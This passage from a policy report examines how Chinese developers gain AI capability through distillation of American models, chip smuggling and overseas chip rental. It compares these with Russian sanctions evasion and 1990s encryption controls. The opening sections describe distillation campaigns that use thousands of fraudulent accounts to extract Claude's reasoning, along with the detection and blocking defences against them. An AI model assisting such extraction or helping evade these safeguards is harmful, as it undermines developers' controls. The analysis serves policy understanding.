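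Building that model takes a lot of computing power, which copying does not replace. Anthropic itself argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. So copying and computing power probably make each other more useful, and both sides of the argument could be partly right. Suppose more computing power alone would add 5 points to a model's score, copying alone would also add 5, and the two together would add 20. Without copying, 15 of the 20 points would be lost, which makes copying look responsible for 75% of the progress. Without the extra computing power, 15 points would also be lost. The two shares add up to 150%, so it is misleading to ask what percentage of Chinese progress comes from copying.

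Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But on 23 November Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power.

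These reports rely on unnamed sources and cover only a few weeks, but they fit the view that distillation speeds up Chinese developers without being their only source of progress. It probably saves them months and a lot of money. Showing that it is the main reason for their progress would take much better evidence than the US government has published. Distillation also can't easily take developers beyond the models they copy, and the Shanghai researchers warned that those who rely heavily on it would be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

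### Defences and their costs

Anthropic's February announcement described account bans, systems for detecting coordinated requests and stricter checks on some kinds of account. Alibaba's alleged campaign came later and averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, compared with roughly 670 in the February figures, so the early defences evidently did not make fraudulent accounts much less productive. Identity checks alone would not have stopped the campaign, because at the $30 per identity assumed earlier for resellers, 25,000 accounts would cost $750,000, or less than three cents per exchange.

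The defences Anthropic described in October seem much more effective. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they reduce the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. The defences mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic restricts who can read that reasoning in newer models, and a classifier blocks requests that try to extract it.

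| Defence | Reported effect | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Tens of thousands closed, some within two hours of an attempt | Small, unless Anthropic closes an account by mistake |
| Restricting access to reasoning | With the other new defences, 90% to 99% less data collected | Some developers have to update their software |
| Blocking suspicious requests | Under 0.1% of legitimate requests wrongly blocked | The customer may pay for a request that gets no answer |
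| Subtly altering answers to suspected copiers | No published figure | A customer under mistaken suspicion gets worse answers without knowing it |

Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% refers to the drop in reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It leaves out final answers, which copiers can still collect. Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects, so undetected campaigns could make the safeguards look more effective than they are. The range is also wide, since ten times as much still leaks at 90% as at 99%.

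At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a business that sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches every one, up to half of the blocked requests could still come from legitimate customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost money, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that legitimate customers can be charged too.

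Altering answers, which the three security agencies recommend, seems the worst of these options for ordinary users. A customer whose request is blocked at least knows to try again or complain, but a programmer who gets a subtly worse answer may build on it without noticing. The agencies also report that the companies doing the copying run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they are the most likely to notice altered answers.

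For the AI company, the largest cost may be lost sales. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers. A less strict rival can sell to those distillers instead. American developers could reduce this problem by exchanging details of fraudulent accounts, but Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

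None of these defences can undo copying that has already happened. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so any abilities they copied may now be in models that anyone can download and train further.

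## Smuggling of AI chips into China

A developer that copies a rival's answers still needs powerful chips to train a model on them, and the United States has tried to keep the best chips out of China since 2022. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The controls still seem to have left China short of chips, because smugglers have to buy and ship each one, whereas a single leaked file can be copied any number of times.

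### What the controls banned and what they allowed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send China chips above certain performance levels. A second rule, which took effect in November 2023, adjusted those levels and added measures against circumvention, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. One of these measures requires a licence to send controlled chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receiving them is in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

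Since then the government has loosened and tightened the controls several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, which the Trump administration later declines to enforce |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, also needs a licence; the government lifts this restriction in July |
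| January 2026 | China may buy the more powerful H200, subject to a 25% fee and a cap |
| November 2026 | Chips need a licence if they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The cap on H200 sales to China was half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated the cap at almost 900,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

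Smuggling means moving chips into China without the required licence, so it excludes renting chips abroad. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could generally still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). For example, Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling leave out overseas rental, so they understate how much restricted computing power Chinese companies could use.

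The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, presents the November rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule applies above a threshold of 12 million on the government's scale of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 each, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers whose headquarters are in the United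 States.

Whether all the earlier renting was lawful is unsettled. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of past arrangements "contestable". There is no evidence yet of how well the rule works. To follow it, suppliers and data centres need to know who ultimately owns each large customer. Anthropic has struggled to find this out about users of Claude.

### The Supermicro case

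The largest alleged smuggling scheme involves servers from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people, including Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. The company is not a defendant. The indictment described about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest, and alleged that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance staff and US officials with false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers.

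One defendant has been convicted. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). His plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that the other defendants took part or that $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the case.

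On 8 December prosecutors charged a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, in an indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao used companies he owned to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports allegations that some of the Chinese customers had ties to the military.

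Megaspeed had already attracted attention because of a gap in its inventory. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) quotes it as saying that it takes its export-control obligations "extremely seriously".

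In September, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published an analysis of Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the chips were often buried in large orders covering many products. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

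These are an investigator's findings and no court has tested them. All 50 shipments together come to only about 0.5% of the alleged Supermicro purchases. C4ADS argues that the true volume is almost certainly larger, because its count includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly. That must be right, but the records can't show even roughly how much larger. The records are mainly useful for showing that restricted chips were still reaching public institutions in China more than three years after the controls began, and that the buyers were willing to leave records of the purchases.

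### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a newer B200 counts as about two and a half.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If another 660,000 were smuggled, as estimated, they made up about 35% of China's computing power for AI. The range of the estimate puts the share between 19% and 57%.

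A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated each step separately, calling the first step diversion and the second resale.

For diversion, it started with a list of indictments and news reports that together allege about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then used the detection formula from the first section, with 80% of allegations accurate and 24.5% of smuggling detected:

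282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000

Epoch AI's own median for this route is only 530,000. Most of the difference comes from two cases. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the alleged total and Megaspeed for 111,000, while the other ten cases add up to about 30,000. The model discounts both large cases, assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

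| How the two big cases are counted | Alleged total | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 282,000 | 920,000 |
| Both at the middle of Epoch AI's range | 191,000 | 620,000 |
| Both at the bottom of the range | 101,000 | 330,000 |

Using the middle of each range removes most of the gap. The rest presumably arises because the model draws values from the whole range instead of using one number.

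The Supermicro and Megaspeed figures may include some of the same chips. In April, Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate because the company that allegedly passed on Supermicro's servers did not appear to be Megaspeed. In the December indictment, however, prosecutors allege that some of those servers were for Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also among the Supermicro servers, the alleged total would fall to 171,000 and the formula would give about 560,000. The overlap is probably much smaller, but Epoch AI could not have allowed for it in April.

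The total depends even more on the detection rate. Epoch AI gives two different upper limits for this rate, 80% and 60%, which produce totals of 282,000 and 376,000 when applied to the full list of allegations. The lower limit of 10% produces a total of nearly 2.3 million.

A single detection rate for every case is also doubtful, because a scheme worth billions is harder to hide than a suitcase of chips. Suppose investigators detect 60% of the smuggling by very large schemes but only 10% of the rest. The two big cases would then imply 336,000 H100-equivalents and the ten small ones 240,000. The total of 576,000 is well below 920,000, and small smugglers would account for a much larger share of the trade than the published cases suggest.

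### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found a similar number of shops claiming to sell the chips.

Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 middlemen in 2024 and that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. To include chips that companies import for themselves, it assumes that middlemen handle about 82% of the trade. For example, 75 middlemen selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year, and the total would be 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000. The full model varies all these numbers and allows for higher sales per middleman in spring 2025, when the ban on H20s increased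 demand. Its median estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the routes by running thousands of simulations and averaging the two results, giving more weight to diversion. Despite this weighting, the combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values. For example, if each route were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million, both would have a median of 500,000. But the median average across the nine possible pairs would be 1.1 million, because five of the pairs include at least one value of 2 million, which raises their average.

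Picking one of the two results at random each time, instead of averaging them, would have given a combined median of around 600,000 and a wider range. Averaging makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. However, five cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

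### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates were fairly close to Epoch AI's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025.

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
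|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled over the two years is about 23% higher than the other two estimates combined. Its estimate of their total computing power is 47% higher because it assumes that smugglers were bringing in newer chips, with B200s and similar models making up about half of the 2025 total. Both the Supermicro indictment and reporters' visits to sellers support this assumption.

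The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and most of its assumptions about how much they sell. All three rely on a small set of newspaper investigations. The sellers who talked to reporters may have exaggerated their business, which would make all three estimates too high.

Averaging two estimates with equally large but unrelated errors reduces the typical error by about 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only about 5%. Three estimates that share most of their inputs therefore provide only slightly more information than one.

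The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of server trade provides a more independent check on the total. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Some of the gap is probably ordinary servers or bookkeeping differences, so it can't confirm the figure of 660,000, but it makes a total of only a few tens of thousands hard to believe.

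### Do the controls still hold China back?

Even 660,000 H100-equivalents could be a small part of what China would have bought if it had been free to. By Epoch AI's reckoning, they are about 3% of the world's computing power for AI, which puts the world's total at about 22 million. China's total of 1.9 million is then 8% or 9% of it. The leak rate used for national blocks can be adapted by dividing the smuggled amount by the extra computing power China would have had without the controls:

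| China's share of the world total without controls | China's total | Extra it would have had | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 1.0 million | 66% |
| 15% | 3.3 million | 2.1 million | 31% |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 5.4 million | 12% |

Nobody can observe the first column, but 15% seems a cautious guess for a country with the world's second-largest economy and several leading AI developers. If that guess is right, the controls kept out about two-thirds of the extra chips. This estimate assumes that China would have made the same number of chips itself with or without the controls, and it ignores chips rented abroad, which made up for some of the shortage.

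There is more direct evidence that China is short of chips. Chinese AI companies describe the shortage as the main bottleneck in their progress, according to CNAS. Buyers also pay a premium of 50% to 100% for smuggled chips, which suggests that demand exceeds supply. But CNAS also cites an older Financial Times story, from September 2024, with a headline saying that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That would be strange if they were very scarce in China at the time.

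The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is falling further behind Nvidia. It projects that the best American chips will be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027. Huawei's own published plans show that its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one. The article argues for keeping the controls and may therefore overemphasize Huawei's troubles, but Huawei is unlikely to plan a weaker chip by choice.

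A single decision to license H200 sales could have supplied China with more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculates that sales up to the cap of 890,000 would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The baseline is presumably what China would otherwise have added during the year. It can't be everything China owns, because an H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, and 890,000 of them would add a little under half to the total implied by Epoch AI's figures, which is equivalent to 1.9 million H100s.

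Legal renting may also have mattered more than smuggling to some companies. Moonshot reportedly feared that losing overseas computing power would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that it could not easily replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

### The argument that controls help Huawei

Opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls limit China's access to chips in the short term but have made its drive for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experienced customers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that giving up the Chinese market harms American technology, though Nvidia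 gains from selling there.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a 2014 national policy to build a world-leading industry in every part of chip production by 2030. In 2025, after the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip, so lifting the controls would not necessarily send Chinese buyers back to Nvidia. The controls have probably strengthened demand for Chinese chips, but separate restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet.

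Each smuggled Nvidia chip reduces the shortage that the export controls were meant to cause, and also takes a sale from Huawei. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that developers avoided domestic chips whenever they could get others. If the United States stopped most smuggling, Chinese laboratories would have less computing power at first, but Huawei would gain customers that have so far not needed its chips.

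### Why chips leak differently from files

A model's weights have to leak only once, because anyone can then be given a copy, whereas smugglers have to get every chip past the restrictions. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of getting something through. If each is carrying one server, about 100 servers get through. If each is carrying a copy of the same file, it is practically certain that at least one copy does. Cutting the chance of success from 10% to 5% would halve the number of smuggled servers but do almost nothing to protect the file.

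The time to the first leak is therefore close to meaningless for chips. Somebody probably smuggled a few chips within weeks of the first controls, and it made no difference to China's AI industry. The measures that matter are the total number of chips smuggled and how fast that total grows compared with the legal supply elsewhere.

Chips also cost money at every step. Servers in the Supermicro case sold for roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any smuggler's premium, while LLaMA's weights cost nothing to download. Chips then need a building, cooling and power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 660,000 of them would use about 460 megawatts before counting the rest of the equipment. Newer chips need somewhat less power for the same work, but the total is still as much as a large power station unit produces. Chips also break down and become outdated, so a country that relies on smuggling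 needs a continuing supply to keep up.

This gives enforcers many chances to intervene, but they have had few resources to do so. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the bureau responsible had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. CNAS recommended rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. The software could reveal which chips had gone missing and who had bought them. Files have no equivalent, since a leaker can easily remove a watermark or ignore it, as with Miqu, and the developer cannot see any further copies.

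A model trained on rented chips in a Malaysian data centre is a file, so it can cross a border on a hard drive or over the internet without any of the chips moving. The January 2025 rules would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration never enforced them and formally removed that control in November 2026. A limit on renting chips therefore has to work before training is finished.

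## Export controls on other dual-use goods and on encryption software

Since 2022, Western governments have restricted exports of the electronics Russia needs for weapons. Russia still gets them, but it pays much more for many of them and probably gets fewer. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software, which people can copy as easily as a model's weights. Those controls held back American companies that sold software abroad but could not keep a free program inside the country.

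### Russia's imports of controlled electronics

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other countries restricted exports to Russia of many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They also agreed on a shorter list of the goods that matter most for weapons. The list now covers 50 product types, each with a six-digit customs code, including integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. China did not join the controls.

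In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics used Russian customs records of individual shipments to measure imports of the 45 product types then on the list.

| Period | Average monthly imports |
|---|---|
| January 2021 – February 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| March – July 2022 | $0.57 billion |
| August – December 2022 | $1.04 billion |
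| January – October 2023 | $0.93 billion |

Imports nearly halved, then recovered within six months. Imports in 2023 were 10% below the pre-invasion average, but that average includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was stockpiling at $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, the average is about $890 million a month, roughly what Russia was spending by 2023.

Direct trade with the countries behind the controls had mostly stopped, but their companies' products kept arriving through other places.

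| Stage of the supply chain, January – October 2023 | Share in countries that imposed controls |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company responsible for the product | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Place of shipment to Russia | 4.8% |

Some of this trade was legal because the controls have exemptions. About 53% of the goods by value were shipped to Russia from mainland China, 23% from Hong Kong, and 5% each from Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) add that technology imports rose sharply in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and that much of this technology probably ended up in Russia.

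The controls look far more effective in more recent estimates. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods was down by more than half for an extended period. China now accounts for about 75% of the reported trade, compared with 25–30% before the war.

Part of the difference from 2023 is probably real. In December 2023 the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and the threat seems to have reduced Russian purchases in India. Russia had been buying $1 million to $10 million worth of one group of listed goods there each month, including electronic components and navigation equipment. By August 2024 the monthly total had reached $137 million. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association in July to warn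 its members, and in September the trade dropped to $7 million.

The rest of the difference may come from the data. Complete Russian customs records are unavailable after 2023, so the tracker relies on other countries' reported exports to Russia. The Emirates publish no figures for individual products, and Kazakhstan stopped publishing them in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts. This distorts the comparison with the years before the war only if the undercount has grown since then, which is likely because sellers now have a reason to hide the trade. For example, if imports had fallen by 40% and a fifth of the remaining imports went unrecorded, the statistics would show a fall of 52%.

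Chinese customs figures show a smaller recent decline. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, China exported $1.9 billion of the listed goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier. Some flows through Central Asia grew that year, according to a report covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

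The effect also varied greatly between products. Before the war, Russia bought most of its listed integrated circuits from the Netherlands. Hong Kong is now the largest supplier, but its sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch ones, and some of the chips it sells are probably Western ones at a higher price. Imports of bearings and optical parts probably fell little, because Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Russia even increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools by buying from China.

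### What Russian buyers pay

In the tracker's July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimated that Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for listed goods in 2025, a premium of about 300%. But across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently.

Both figures can be right even though China is the main supplier, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a part normally costs $10 from China and $30 on average worldwide, and a Russian buyer pays a Chinese seller $40. The premium is 300% over the normal Chinese price but only 33% over the world price. Russia also got some goods from other countries at or below the world price, which lowers the overall figure. The 300% figure therefore overstates how much more Russia pays than it would with free access to every supplier.

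*From sanctions to price surges*, a separate Bank of Finland study (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), looked at how prices changed. China's prices for export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72% relative to those for other buyers (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). A 300% premium after that rise would mean Russia was already paying about 2.3 times the normal price in 2021. That is possible, since Risinger and Hilgenstock also found a premium before the war.

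All these figures come from dividing the value of a shipment by the number or weight of the goods. If Russian factories started buying better machines under the same customs code, the price per machine would rise even if no seller charged more for the same machine. The results also depend on how researchers treat extreme prices, which Risinger and Hilgenstock capped. They did not claim that the controls caused the premium.

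Wartime demand could also have raised prices, but higher demand alone should increase the quantity sold as well. For ball bearings, Fortune (2025) reported that the value of Chinese exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price roughly doubled. The higher price and lower quantity suggest that bearings became harder to get. A study that measured only dollar value would have missed the fall in quantity and shown the trade growing.

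### How researchers infer diversion from trade data

Customs records rarely follow a product from a factory in Germany through a middleman in Central Asia to a buyer in Russia. Researchers instead look for countries that suddenly import more of a controlled product and also export more of it to Russia. Here are some invented figures for one product and one transit country:

| Yearly trade | 2021 | 2023 |
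|---|---|---|
| EU exports of the controlled product to Russia | $200 million | $20 million |
| EU exports of it to the transit country | $10 million | $40 million |
| EU exports of similar uncontrolled products to the transit country | $100 million | $150 million |
| The transit country's exports of the controlled product to Russia | $1 million | $25 million |

EU exports of uncontrolled products to the transit country grew by 50%. At the same rate, exports of the controlled product would have grown to $15 million, but they reached $40 million. The transit country's exports of the product to Russia rose by $24 million, almost as much as the $25 million excess, and the obvious explanation is that the goods were diverted to Russia.

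The $24 million in goods still replaces only about 13% of the $180 million in lost direct exports. If middlemen added 50% to the price, the goods were worth only $16 million when they left the EU, and the share falls to about 9%.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, found a similar pattern in real monthly data for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. After March 2022, EU exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 30% compared with other goods. According to a summary by the development bank that published the paper, the increase was a small fraction of what the EU had stopped selling directly to Russia, though it could be large for particular products.

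The comparison with uncontrolled goods can understate diversion. Many Western companies also stopped selling ordinary products in Russia, and middlemen may have rerouted those too. Some of the 50% growth in the example could therefore be trade on its way to Russia, and subtracting it would hide part of the diversion. The comparison can also overstate diversion. A transit country may need more routers because its own economy is growing, and the routers it sends to Russia may be Chinese ones with the same customs code.

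Large trading hubs are harder still to assess. Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates import so many of these goods from the West that Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate out the part that goes on to Russia. The method therefore works best for small countries, but the amounts there matter least.

In a later version of the study, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov describe goods that are sent across Russia to a neighbouring country but never arrive. The country of origin records an export, but the destination records no import. Researchers can spot this by comparing the two sets of records, as Epoch AI did for servers sent from Malaysia to China, although ordinary errors and delays also cause mismatches.

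A sudden change after a government acts is usually better evidence than a gradual rise. India's exports of the listed goods fell by 95% in one month, soon after the American warning, and it is hard to think of a civilian reason for the drop. But the timing can't show whether the goods stopped moving or switched to a route with worse records.

### PGP and the encryption rules

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Someone put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

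Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained throughout that he had not posted the program online himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" and wanted people to pass it around. Even if prosecutors could have proved who posted it, they would have had to convince a court that posting a file on the internet was an export. Dubois noted while the investigation was still open that there was no law on this.

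The government dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without giving a reason. Speaking to the Wall Street Journal, the prosecutor, William Keane, warned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export" (reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996). The law had not changed, but PGP was available worldwide, and the only person the government had publicly pursued over its spread faced no charges.

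The rules also let people send code abroad in print that they could not legally send electronically, as critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* pointed out. PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, had come out as a book in 1995, and a reader in another country could scan it or type it in.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the government required a licence before he could publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. In May 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that ruling when it decided to rehear the case.

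The rehearing never took place, because in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. Companies could now export most encryption products of any strength after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code online as long as they told the government where it was. Bernstein's lawsuit, software companies that were losing foreign customers, and the strong encryption already available abroad all added to the pressure for this change.

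The controls had more effect on those companies than on PGP. For most of the 1990s American firms sold foreigners deliberately weakened products, often with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days with borrowed computer time. Foreigners who cared about privacy could get PGP for free, so the controls mainly delayed strong encryption for casual users, who relied on whatever came with their web browser. These users were of less interest to American intelligence agencies than the people who sought out strong encryption. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

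PGP is a much better guide to what happens after model weights leak, or after a developer publishes them on purpose, than to how well a developer can keep them secret. Once the weights are out, the law can only punish individuals, and the government failed to do even that in the PGP case. PGP is a poor guide to secrecy because Zimmermann wanted people to have the program, and anyone could read its source code. The mathematics was public too, so a foreign programmer without a copy could have written something similar. A laboratory with a closed model wants to keep the weights private, and a rival who knows roughly how the laboratory trained the model still needs a great deal of data and computing power to produce an equivalent.

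The Bernstein rulings may not help someone who publishes weights either. The appeal judges stressed that programmers use source code to share ideas, and left open whether the same protection covers code that only machines read. Weights are closer to that kind of code, since hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States came close to controlling weights in January 2025, with a rule that would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train the model. Officials would normally have refused applications, except for 18 favoured destinations such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

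A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) would also have required companies storing the most advanced weights abroad to meet security conditions, because thieves can copy weights instantly. The rule put no new limits on API access. In June 2026, however, the government treated API access to Anthropic's models as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented.

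The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. Much as with printed source code, a developer that could not send its weights to one customer in India could lawfully have published them for everyone. The exemption also covered closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, the control on any model would probably have lapsed within about a year.

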